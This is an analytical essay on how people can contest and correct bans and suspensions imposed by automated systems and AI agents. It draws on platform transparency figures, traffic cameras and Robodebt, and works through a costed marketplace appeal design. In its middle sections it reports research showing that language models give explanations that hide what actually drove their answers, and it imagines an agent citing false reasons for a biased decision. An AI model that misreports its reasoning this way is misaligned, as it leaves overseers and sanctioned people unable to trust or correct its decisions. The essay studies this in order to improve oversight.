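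AI companies also ban users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, detects violations by using Claude models as classifiers, which sort messages into categories, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

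The share of bans that were appealed hardly changed, at about 3.5 percent, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, from 3.3 to 10.6 percent. Anthropic may have made a larger share of its bans wrongly as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more generous. If we calculate the limits as we did for camera fines, the share of wrong bans in 2026 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 97 percent.

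A banned user also needs to know the accusation in enough detail to contest it. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. A user who knew only which of these applied could deny it but could not show which message the classifier had misread.

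YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025 and allows one appeal per channel, but it has not published how many appeals succeed, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. It has said only that it reverses "a small percentage" of enforcement actions, as Search Engine Journal reports. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42 percent of users' appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025, though many of these appeals may have been about single posts rather than whole accounts.

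Europeans can also take a dispute to an independent body under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, and over 5,000 were within its remit. It decided fewer than 150 on the evidence, because the platforms did not supply the posts behind the other suspensions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 35 percent of those it could examine. That rate may not apply to the rest, since the platforms effectively determined which cases it saw. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, MyJoyOnline reports.

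When the centre does not have the posts, it usually makes a default decision in the user's favour. Its decisions are not binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence and keep the ban, whereas New York could not uphold a camera fine without a photograph.

Gig-work apps can take away a person's income in the same way, as the drivers who took Uber to court in Amsterdam found.

### Has an AI agent itself sanctioned anyone?

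Some platforms already let AI act without a person approving each decision. Meta says its AI reviews a post and, depending on the result, typically takes no action, demotes the post or removes it. Such a system fits a broad definition of an AI agent, but it is much simpler than an agent that investigates a person, chooses a penalty and carries it out over several steps.

Published figures don't show how many sanctions such agents have imposed. Meta's report separates automated account closures from others, while Anthropic's gives only a total. Neither would distinguish a ban by an agent that had spent a day reading someone's messages from a ban by a simple filter. The few publicly documented cases come mainly from people who complained loudly, and they involve AI moderation rather than more independent agents.

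One of them is Oleksandr, who ran the YouTube channel Chase Car. According to Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle*, YouTube's AI stopped his advertising income in 2024 for reusing other people's content, and a human reviewer restored it. That did not prevent YouTube from terminating the channel a few months later, in November, for spam and deceptive practices. An automated system rejected his appeal at once. In July 2025 an EU dispute body ruled for him, but YouTube did not reinstate the channel.

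Publicity worked better for another creator, SplashPlate. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports that YouTube repeatedly told him his termination was "final", then restored the channel on 10 December 2025 after his case attracted wide attention. Meta also often reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases with it. Journalists can therefore serve as a route of appeal, but only for people whose stories interest them.

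### What made camera fines correctable

Four features made it possible to correct camera fines, though authorities often failed to use them. The driver could check the fine against a written rule and a record of the event. The penalty was small and easy to refund, and thousands of similar fines could be compared.

| Feature | Michigan and Robodebt | Account bans | An AI agent's sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
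| A written rule | Fraud in Michigan depended on intent, and Robodebt's averaging was unlawful | Published policies, often with vague terms | Only if the operator writes one precise enough to test |
| A checkable record | Income totals without the right dates | Posts or messages that the user may not be shown | A log of what the agent read and did, if the operator keeps it |
| A small, reversible penalty | Often thousands of dollars, with debt collection | Loss of contacts, files or income from the first day | Depends on what the operator allows the agent to do |
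| Many comparable cases | Yes, because one program treated everyone alike | Partly, since cases differ widely | Perhaps not, if the agent reasons differently in each case |

Comparable cases matter most when someone is looking for other people affected by the same fault. Michigan could list every case that its computer had decided alone, and Australia could search for every debt that used averaging. An AI agent might cite a missed payment in one case and an odd email in the next. If it had misunderstood a kind of receipt, no database field would mark the people affected, and the operator would have to search the text of every file. Making the agent fill in standard fields, such as the rule it applied and the documents it relied on, would make some of those people easier to find.

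### When the rule is vague

A speeding fine is wrong if the car was under the limit, but it is harder to say when a ban for "egregious" conduct is wrong. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published its first ruling on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It upheld the ban because the user had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But it found that Meta lacked a clear framework for deciding which violations were serious enough for an immediate ban.

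Suppose 60 of 100 trained reviewers would ban a user and 40 would not. If the company bans the user and a randomly chosen reviewer hears the appeal, the user has a 40 percent chance of winning. A reversal would not show that the first decision was a mistake. When trained reviewers disagree about how a rule applies, the reversal rate partly measures that disagreement.

In hate speech cases, the dispute body overturned 45 percent of the platforms' decisions to remove posts and 70 percent of their decisions to leave reported posts up. These rates exaggerate how common such disagreement is, because the people who brought the disputes already thought the platform was wrong. Still, simply making the software stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

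An AI agent could apply a vague rule more consistently than a hundred reviewers. That would be fairer to users, whose outcomes would no longer depend on which reviewer they got. But if the agent misread the rule, it would misread it for everyone, and no disagreement among reviewers would reveal the mistake.

### When one action leads to another

A camera fine is usually a single step, but platforms often build a sanction from many smaller steps. Meta gives accounts strikes that expire after a year, and closes accounts that collect enough of them. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta had restricted the user ten times before the ban.

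Suppose that an account closes after five strikes and that 5 percent of strikes are wrong, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of the five is wrong is

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23.

About 23 percent of bans would then fall short of the company's threshold. Users have little reason to contest a first strike, which usually brings only a warning, and by the fifth they may not remember the post that led to the first. The Supreme Court refused the Illinois truck driver a prior hearing because he could have contested each conviction. That reason is weaker for strikes that have little effect until they add up to a ban.

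An agent with wider powers would make this worse. If it suspected a market trader of selling fakes, it might freeze her payments, email her customers, close her account and report her to a fraud database that other companies use. Reopening the account would reverse only one of these actions. Her customers would still have the email, and another company might already have refused her a loan because of the database entry. Each action would also seem to support the next, since a frozen account looks suspicious to anyone who does not know why the agent froze it.

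To undo this, the operator would need a list of everything the agent did, in order, and of everyone it told, whereas a camera programme needs little more than the payment record.

### What a refund leaves undone

Robodebt's victims have received refunds, but compensation continues. The first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. Two recipients asked the court to reopen it because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence their lawyers had not had. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

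The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) lists harms that refunds could not repair. The settlement offers up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. People can also claim if a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they then became mentally ill. The Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

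Measuring such harm is slow and expensive. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, with a proposed range of A$350 to A$1,750, or an individual assessment that may need medical evidence. Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments after individual assessment should start in mid-2028, nine years after the scheme's last full year. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, an eighth of the compensation.

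People also had to register. About 125,000 did, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, while roughly 433,000 had received wrongful debts. As with Chicago's camera settlement, many people who might have had a claim did not make one.

Delay can do harm even when nobody falls ill. The European dispute body took an average of 65 days to decide a case. A trader who earned A$800 a week through a suspended account would lose about A$7,400 in that time, and getting the account back would not recover the lost income. By contrast, a New York driver who asks for a hearing by the deadline pays nothing until the judge decides.

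Suspending every sanction during an appeal would solve this for the trader but could endanger others. The journalist with the bullseye over her face had to use her contacts at Meta to get the account closed, and the Oversight Board criticised the company for exposing her to danger for so long. Restoring that account while the user appealed would have prolonged the danger. If a company suspects the trader of breaking sales rules, it could hold back part of her income and let her keep working. The Board noted that Meta had no option between an immediate permanent ban and letting strikes accumulate, and suggested long but temporary suspensions for some serious cases.

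### Could an AI agent be easier to correct than a camera?

An AI agent has some advantages over a camera and the hurried person who checks its pictures. A Baltimore police officer who spent nine seconds on a ticket signed it but gave no reasons. An agent could record each document it read, the rule it applied and why it rejected an innocent explanation. It could also answer the sanctioned person's questions at any hour and consider new evidence without making them take a day off work.

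An AI agent could also make reviews of past cases much cheaper. If Michigan's reviewers had spent half an hour on each of the 62,784 cases, the work would have taken 17 people a year. An agent could do it in days and send the doubtful cases to staff. Authorities would then have less excuse for waiting until a court forced them to review past cases.

These advantages depend partly on whether the recorded reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They nudged models towards wrong answers, for instance by arranging the example questions so that the correct option was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the nudge, instead giving plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

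Models that write out their reasoning before answering did somewhat better, but still left out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, so an operator would have to test the one it uses.

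Suppose an agent flags a benefit claimant mainly because of her postcode but writes that her receipts look inconsistent. She proves that the receipts are genuine and wins her appeal. Her neighbours, whom the agent flagged for the same hidden reason, still have to defend their own receipts.

A log of actions is more trustworthy than the agent's written explanation, because ordinary software can record which files the agent opened and which account it closed. Operators can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a police officer's decision. If the agent flags the claimant in 45 of 100 runs with her real postcode and in 20 of 100 with another, the postcode affects the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. Rerunning a case requires the operator to keep the case file and the exact version of the model, which may be difficult if a vendor updates the model every few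 months.

Asking the same agent to look again is much less useful. Michigan's program would have found the same people guilty again, and averaging the same income always gives the same debt. A different model might catch some of the errors, but models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes, just as two human reviewers can both mistake a wallet for a phone.

Better records would not have ended Robodebt much sooner either. The department already had evidence of the fault in legal advice, complaints from its own staff and hundreds of tribunal decisions. An agent's logs would have added to that evidence, but the same officials would still have decided whether anyone else saw it.

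## How should a correction channel for an AI agent be built?

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to find dishonest sellers. The agent reads listings, invoices and messages, and suspends 10,000 accounts a month, 300 of them (3 percent) wrongly. An average seller takes in $200 a day through the site and keeps $50 after paying for stock, postage and fees. If a wrongly suspended seller who gets no correction needs 60 days to rebuild the business elsewhere, each uncorrected mistake costs the seller $3,000. A month of uncorrected mistakes costs sellers $900,000. A real marketplace would have to replace these assumed figures with its own.

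Of the 300 mistakes, 200 are unrelated. The other 100 come from one system-wide fault, introduced by an update at the start of the month that made the agent read dates month first. Ana, who sells bicycle lights, has a supplier's invoice dated 05/11/2026, meaning 5 November. The agent reads it as 11 May, concludes that she has no recent proof of where her stock comes from, and marks her account for suspension.

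### What the agent may do alone

The agent should act alone only where the marketplace could put things right afterwards from its own records.

| Action | Can the marketplace undo it? | Who decides | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one listing | Yes | The agent | At once |
| Hold back part of a seller's payouts | Yes, with interest | The agent | At once |
| Suspend an account | Yes, if it also pays for lost income | The agent | After seven days' warning |
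| Suspend a hijacked account or a seller of dangerous goods | Yes, if it also pays for lost income | The agent | At once |
| Close an account for good, keep the money, email customers or report the seller to other companies | Not fully | A person | After any appeal |

The evidence from traffic cameras only suggests this rule. Authorities could easily refund a wrong fine, but English drivers who had lost a job because of one had to prove it. No camera programme has had to sort penalties by how easily it could reverse them, because each programme's cameras lead to only one or two kinds of penalty.

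Suppose 2,000 of the month's suspensions are urgent and start at once, while 8,000 come with a seven-day warning. If 3 percent of each group are wrong, 60 of the urgent suspensions and 240 of the others are mistakes, and all the misread invoices are among the 240. A seller who replies during the seven days keeps trading until someone has decided the case.

Offenders will use the warning and the stay to keep offending. Of the 8,000 sellers with a warning, 7,760 deserve suspension. If they cheat buyers on 15 percent of their sales, or $30 a day each, they will take about $1.6 million in the seven days. The warning saves the 240 innocent sellers at most $84,000 over the same week, so on its own it costs buyers nearly 20 times what it saves those sellers.

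The marketplace can avoid most of this cost because it handles the buyers' payments. If it holds back a quarter of each warned seller's payouts, it has $50 a day to cover $30 of refunds. Ana gets her withheld money back with interest, though she goes a week or more without her usual profit. The agent can hold back more if it suspects that most of a seller's goods are fake. If a refund could not repair the harm, as with a charger that catches fire, the suspension should start at once. The marketplace could also refuse another stay to any seller who has lost an appeal in the past year.

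New York's camera system supports pausing money penalties during a challenge, since drivers who ask for a hearing in time pay nothing until the judge decides. It doesn't show whether a pause is safe when the accused can go on doing harm, because a fine punishes something that has already happened. The evidence on warnings is suggestive. Some drivers in Western Australia collected several seatbelt fines before the first letter reached them, and an earlier notice would have given them a chance to change.

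### A notice that lets the seller find the mistake

Ana's notice should state the rule that sellers of branded goods need an invoice from the past 90 days. It should also show her invoice beside the date the agent read from it, 11 May 2026, so she can spot the error in seconds. One button should let her reply with a short message and a document. If the notice said only that the marketplace could not verify her supplier, she might send the same invoice again, and the agent would misread it again.

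Experience with traffic cameras supports showing people the evidence against them. A man in Suffolk County won his case by pointing out that the plate in the video differed from his by one digit. English drivers affected by the motorway fault couldn't check for the error in this way because they were not told which limit the camera had applied. It is less certain that making it easier to reply would lead more people to do so, because the share of people who appeal varies widely even among places where appealing is easy.

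If 40 percent of wrongly suspended sellers and 10 percent of the others reply, the marketplace receives 120 replies from innocent sellers and 970 from offenders, or 1,090 in all. These rates are guesses, set far above the 3.5 percent of banned users who appeal to Anthropic, on the assumption that people fight harder for their income. If innocent sellers replied as rarely as New York drivers contest a fine, the marketplace would hear from nine of them.

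### Who hears the reply, and by when

A person outside the team that runs the agent should decide each reply, with access to everything the agent saw and the power to overturn the suspension without anyone's permission. The record supports this independence, since London's adjudicators cancelled 27 percent of the penalties that authorities chose to defend. The record also shows that reviewers who look at the same picture can repeat the same mistake, so they should read the seller's reply and the documents before they see the agent's reasoning.

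Reviewing 1,090 replies at half an hour each takes 545 hours, the work of about four full-time staff. If the reviewers recognise nine mistakes in ten, they restore 108 of the 120 innocent sellers who replied.

The reviewers have five days to answer a warned seller, or two in an urgent case. If they miss the deadline, the suspension lapses, and the marketplace can start again only with new evidence. At a 2 percent miss rate, about 22 suspensions would lapse each month, about 20 of them against offenders. The marketplace can reduce that number by hiring more reviewers. Dangerous goods need an exception. If the reviewers miss the deadline in such a case, it goes to a senior manager, who has to decide that day.

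Without a deadline, appeals can drag on. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of seller appeals on a large marketplace, describes one case that went through three stages over 107 days. Ana's income over that time would be $5,350. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), a law article on when people accept decisions by AI, recommends short, published timelines and says that "silence should not default to denial". London's tribunal gives some support for going further and cancelling the sanction by default when an appeal goes unanswered. More than half of the successful appeals there succeeded because the authority did not contest them, and the system has kept working.

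### Finding the sellers who never reply

After the replies, 192 innocent sellers are still suspended or about to be. Reviewers wrongly refused 12 of them, and the other 180 never replied. Ben, whose invoice has the same problem as Ana's, mistook the notice for spam.

The marketplace has to group its reversals by cause to find people like Ben. For each suspension, the agent fills in standard fields, including the rule, the document it relied on and the date it read. Reviewers record why they overturned each one. Suppose the agent handles ten types of case, each with about 1,000 suspensions and normally about seven reversals a month. A sensible rule would be to take the agent off any type that reaches 15 reversals in 30 days. If nothing was wrong, chance would trigger this rule for one of the ten types roughly once a year.

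The date fault makes the agent wrongly suspend or warn eight sellers a day. Replies and reviews take about a week, so reversals start in the second week, and the number of reversals passes 15 on about the twelfth day. By then the agent has wrongly sanctioned nearly 100 sellers. If nobody had stopped it, it would have wrongly sanctioned about 140 more by the end of the month. Staff now decide the invoice cases until engineers have fixed the fault.

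The evidence from traffic cameras only suggests that a threshold for automatic shutdown would help. National Highways cut off its faulty data nine months after first learning of a problem, and an automatic rule might have done so sooner. Chicago's early warning system compares ticket counts, but no programme seems to have published a number of reversals at which a camera must stop.

The threshold also depends on people replying. If only 3 percent of the sellers with misread invoices replied, there would be about three extra reversals and the agent would keep running. The marketplace therefore needs a random audit too. Each month auditors check 400 of the 10,000 suspensions, including some that reviewers upheld. On average they find 12 mistakes, four of them misread dates, which is enough for an attentive auditor to notice the pattern. Traffic cameras provide good evidence for auditing, since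 an outside audit exposed how far Baltimore had understated its errors.

Once somebody knows the cause, finding the other affected sellers is quick. A short program rereads the invoice dates in the roughly 500 suspensions the agent has issued since the update. It skips invoices from the 13th of a month or later, because the agent could not have mistaken 13 for a month. Suppose 64 affected sellers have not yet been restored and the program finds 60 of them. The marketplace restores all 60, including Ben, without waiting for a claim. If the search finishes two days after the agent stops, about 30 of them are still in their warning week and have lost no trade. The rest have lost three or four days. The warning therefore protects even sellers who ignore it, because it gives the marketplace time to find its own mistake.

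Cancelling all 500 invoice suspensions would be simpler, but it would also let about 400 offenders go. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that cancelling every benefits decision made by a faulty system could overwhelm the agency and leave claimants in limbo, although it may be necessary if the system systematically refused eligible people. English police cancelled far more cases than the fault had affected, but they had to prove each case beyond reasonable doubt. A marketplace with good records can be more selective.

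The traffic camera cases support both the look-back and restoration without requiring a claim. The Irish police refunded more than 900 drivers who had not asked, while Chicago's settlement required drivers to file for their money. Auditors should also sample cases the look-back cleared, in case there is a second fault, as there was in England.

The audit itself restores about five more sellers. That leaves 127 of the original 300.

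### Would AI-written appeals swamp the reviewers?

AI tools have removed much of the effort of writing an appeal. In *Cameras Write Britain's Parking Fines in Seconds* (2026), the parking company Parksy advertises an AI that answers drivers' fines for them. Such tools also help people with good cases. *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man Win A Parking Ticket Dispute* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a driver who used the chatbot in a three-year dispute until the operators dropped the case.

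Courts and agencies are already getting more requests. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some letters there ran to more than 4,000 pages. In England, applications for judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, were on course to reach 5,260 in 2026, up 44 percent on 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI, but Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, leave the cause open. Schmitz and colleagues likewise say they cannot prove from their data what caused the surges, and they found that the strain on services has been moderate so far.

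Suppose AI tools raise the reply rate to 80 percent of the innocent sellers and 50 percent of the offenders. The marketplace would receive 5,090 replies instead of 1,090. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 2,545 hours, the work of about 17 staff. But reviewers would restore 216 innocent sellers instead of 108, without any search or audit.

The marketplace is easier to protect than a court because only suspended sellers can reply, and only once for each suspension, so it can never receive more than 10,000 replies a month. It can also limit the length of each reply. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of American federal complaints by people without lawyers, gives some evidence that a form helps. Among free-text complaints, those that software flagged as AI-written had a median citation density of 6.01, against 3.98 for complaints from before AI tools. Among complaints on standard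 forms, the flagged ones cited less law. If a short form cut each review to ten minutes, 5,090 replies would take about 850 hours.

A fee would reduce the number of appeals faster. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments turn to fees and similar obstacles because they can introduce them quickly, but that these mostly deter poorer and less confident people. The researchers recommend preparing in advance, with structured forms, verified identity and limits per person. Experience with traffic cameras also suggests that a fee is unnecessary, since London's tribunal charges nothing and has to punish few frivolous appeals. But that experience is weak evidence about replies that take no effort to write.

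### Could a second AI judge appeals against the first?

The closest evidence comes from the marketplace that Du and colleagues studied. Two of the three researchers worked at Amazon. Sellers had appealed against restrictions, a first reviewer had refused the appeals, and a second person had reviewed the refusals. The researchers tested whether an AI could predict the second person's decision. A language model on its own agreed with the human 70.8 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5 percent when they let it ask for missing evidence instead of guessing, and to 95.8 percent when they also gave it a structured record of how people had corrected earlier refusals, including which checks they had made.

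The system ran on live appeals from January 2026. It agreed with the human reviewer in 132 of the first 136 cases (97 percent) and never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. The published breakdown implies that it refused one of the 48 sellers whom the reviewer reinstated. In three other cases, it asked for more information where the reviewer had refused. Du and colleagues say staff settled the disputed cases with tools the AI lacked, such as physical stock checks.

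These results are worth taking seriously, because refusing one innocent seller out of 48 is better than the one in ten assumed above for human reviewers. But 48 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of one in ten, and agreeing with a human reviewer also means copying that reviewer's mistakes. The human reviewers reinstated more than a third of the sellers the first reviewer had refused, which strongly supports a second review, whoever does it.

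An AI reviewer may also be more consistent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he seemed to deserve sympathy. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant. Other models mostly behaved like GPT-4o. If a marketplace used such a reviewer, Ana's chances would not depend on how movingly she wrote. But a reviewer that always follows the rules will also enforce bad ones, and Posner and Saran leave open whether the model was the better judge.

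In *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), some AI reviewers accepted a customer's unverified claim that a missing requirement had been met, though the strongest model tested never did. Whoever reviews Ana's reply should therefore check her invoice with the supplier. A second AI could also repeat the first one's mistake of reading 05/11 as 11 May, or follow past cases that the first one decided wrongly. A marketplace can test how much past cases influence the reviewer with the method in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which reverses the recorded outcomes of those cases and measures how much the model's decisions change.

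Letting the second AI grant appeals but never refuse them would save reviewers little time. If it granted 86 of the 108 successful appeals by itself, it would save 43 of the reviewers' 545 hours. Nearly nine in ten replies come from offenders, so most of the work is in refusals, where a mistake leaves an innocent person suspended.

An AI that helps human reviewers would save more time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for courts reviewing default judgments, which are given against people who have not answered a lawsuit. The tool checks each legal requirement and cites the documents. People using it reviewed the average requirement 25.9 percent faster, and made up to 62 percent fewer errors on requirements that needed a lot of searching. The same speed-up would save the marketplace about 141 hours a month.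 *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of work in content moderation, where AI decides the easy cases and prepares reasons for human experts in the hard ones.

The marketplace could later let the second AI refuse appeals, if it proves accurate enough. For a few months it would judge the same replies as the human reviewers, along with planted cases of sellers known to be innocent. It could then take over the types of case in which it misses fewer innocent sellers than the reviewers do. Anyone it refused could still ask for a person to review the case, which sellers in Europe can generally demand by law when the decision is fully automated. Traffic cameras offer no evidence on letting an AI refuse appeals, because people have decided the appeals against camera fines.

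A second AI would be most useful for sellers who don't appeal. Suppose a different model rereads every suspension still in force and sends staff the cases where it disagrees. If it flags 60 percent of the 127 remaining mistakes and 3 percent of the justified suspensions, staff have to read 366 files, which takes 183 hours. If they correct the usual nine in ten of the mistakes they review, they restore 69 more sellers and leave 58 wrongly suspended. An error by this AI wastes half an hour of a staff member's time or leaves a seller no worse off, so it needs much less testing than an AI that rejects appeals.

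### What it costs, and who pays

At $40 an hour, the month looks like this:

| Step | Innocent sellers restored | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 108 | 545 | $21,800 |
| Halt and look-back | 60 | 335 | $13,400 |
| Random audit | 5 | 200 | $8,000 |
| Second AI's search | 69 | 183 | $7,320 |
| Total | 242 | 1,263 | $50,520 |

The halt is expensive because staff have to decide roughly 600 invoice cases by hand for the rest of the month. The whole channel costs about $5 per suspension. Each mistake costs a seller $3,000, so the channel would be worth running if it spared 17 sellers the full loss.

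The main alternative to a correction channel is a human check before each suspension. At half an hour each, 10,000 checks would cost $200,000. If the checkers caught 90 percent of mistakes, 30 innocent sellers would still lose $90,000 between them, for a total of $290,000. The correction channel costs less to run, but sellers lose more under it. Those restored late lose about $100,000, and the 58 whose mistaken suspensions nobody finds lose $174,000, which brings the total to about $325,000. Checking first is therefore cheaper if the checkers catch more than about 86 percent of mistakes.

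That is hard for people who see 97 justified cases for every three mistakes and have not heard the seller's side. Baltimore's police spent nine seconds on each ticket. Queensland's reviewers did much better, but they rejected 19 of every 20 flags. The marketplace could spend its money on early checks for the types of case with the most errors, and rely on the correction channel for the rest.

The marketplace loses little from a wrong suspension, because Ana's customers will buy their lights from another seller on the site. It should therefore pay each restored seller $50 for every day lost, without asking for proof. This would cost about $100,000 a month, mostly for sellers whom the audit and the second AI find after several weeks.

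But if the marketplace paid only for the mistakes it found, it would save about $108,000 a month by cancelling the audit and the second AI's search. An outside auditor should instead estimate the total number of mistakes from the random sample. In this example the estimate would be 300, and the marketplace would pay a fund that helps sellers with disputes $3,000 for each of the 58 it had not found. Finding one of those a few weeks into the suspension costs the marketplace about $1,250, so it gains by looking. A month's sample of 400 could easily give an error rate anywhere from 1.5 to 5 percent, so the charge should be based on a year's samples, which would narrow the range to about 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A vendor that supplies the agent should earn a flat fee and share the charge.

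The evidence from cameras that such payments work is only suggestive, since there appears to be no public record of anyone collecting the damages in Maryland's law. Compensation is rare for AI systems in general. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found it in only 65 of the AI incidents studied, about 6 percent. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes a program that pays for the harm left by an AI agent's action from a bond posted in advance, with a procedure for challenging the claim. The marketplace in this example would need a bond of about $275,000 a month.

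Every month, the channel's operator should publish the suspensions, replies and reversals for each type of case, along with the causes, the missed deadlines, the audit's estimate and any halts. The history of traffic cameras supports publishing this information, because Baltimore kept its camera audit secret and neither drivers nor Chicago could learn from it. The exact thresholds for suspicion can stay private, since offenders would use them to avoid detection.

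### How other proposals compare

Two recent works set out similar channels. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI that cities use to plan public space, proposes four tiers of recourse. The word here covers remedies in general, not only what people can change about their own conduct. On the marketplace, the tiers would work as follows:

- Informal correction would let Ana fix a misleading statement about how the agent works.
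- Output contestation would let her challenge her own suspension.
- Use contestation would let sellers object if the marketplace pointed an agent built to find fakes at rude messages instead.
- A system-level challenge would let a group of sellers demand an audit, or the agent's withdrawal, when the harm is systematic.

The design above lacks the third, and the marketplace should add it. Georgia's experience with traffic cameras supports this, because some of the strongest complaints there were about towns enforcing school-zone limits outside school hours. Mushkani also lists clusters of complaints as a reason to pause a system, but doesn't specify a number.

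Abiri starts instead by asking why people accept power at all, and argues that they need a credible second look as well as accuracy. The proposal includes an easy way to object, an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the record, remedies that make the person whole, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes they lead to. Abiri warns that appeals become a performance if they never change anything.

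| Element | Mushkani | Abiri |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Yes, with no stated result if missed | Short and published, and silence is not a refusal |
| Independent reviewer | An outside office hears appeals | An internal unit, with an outside body above it |
| Learning across cases | Complaint clusters can pause the system | Recurring appeals lead to new rules |
| People who never object | Audits, if a complaint or schedule triggers them | Not among the three elements |

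Both proposals depend mainly on people objecting. In the marketplace, replies alone restore 108 of the 300 sellers. The design restores another 134 who never replied or lost their appeal, and the marketplace finds them by counting, sampling and searching.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts remedies by whether they halt, correct, compensate for or prevent harm, which helps to check for gaps. The stay halts harm, restoration corrects it, the daily payment compensates for it, and taking the agent off a type of case prevents more of it. Real disputes often end with much less. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists outcomes ranging from reinstated benefits and withdrawn systems to public statements without any action.

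No one has run any of these designs in full. Mushkani says the framework has not yet gone through a full municipal cycle of buying, using, updating and retiring a system. Abiri's claim that a second look makes people accept authority is also hard to confirm from traffic cameras, because no study of them has measured whether better corrections increase support. A marketplace could test the claim cheaply by giving a random half of the sellers who lose their appeals a reviewer's written reasons and the other half a refusal without reasons, then asking both groups whether the decision was fair.
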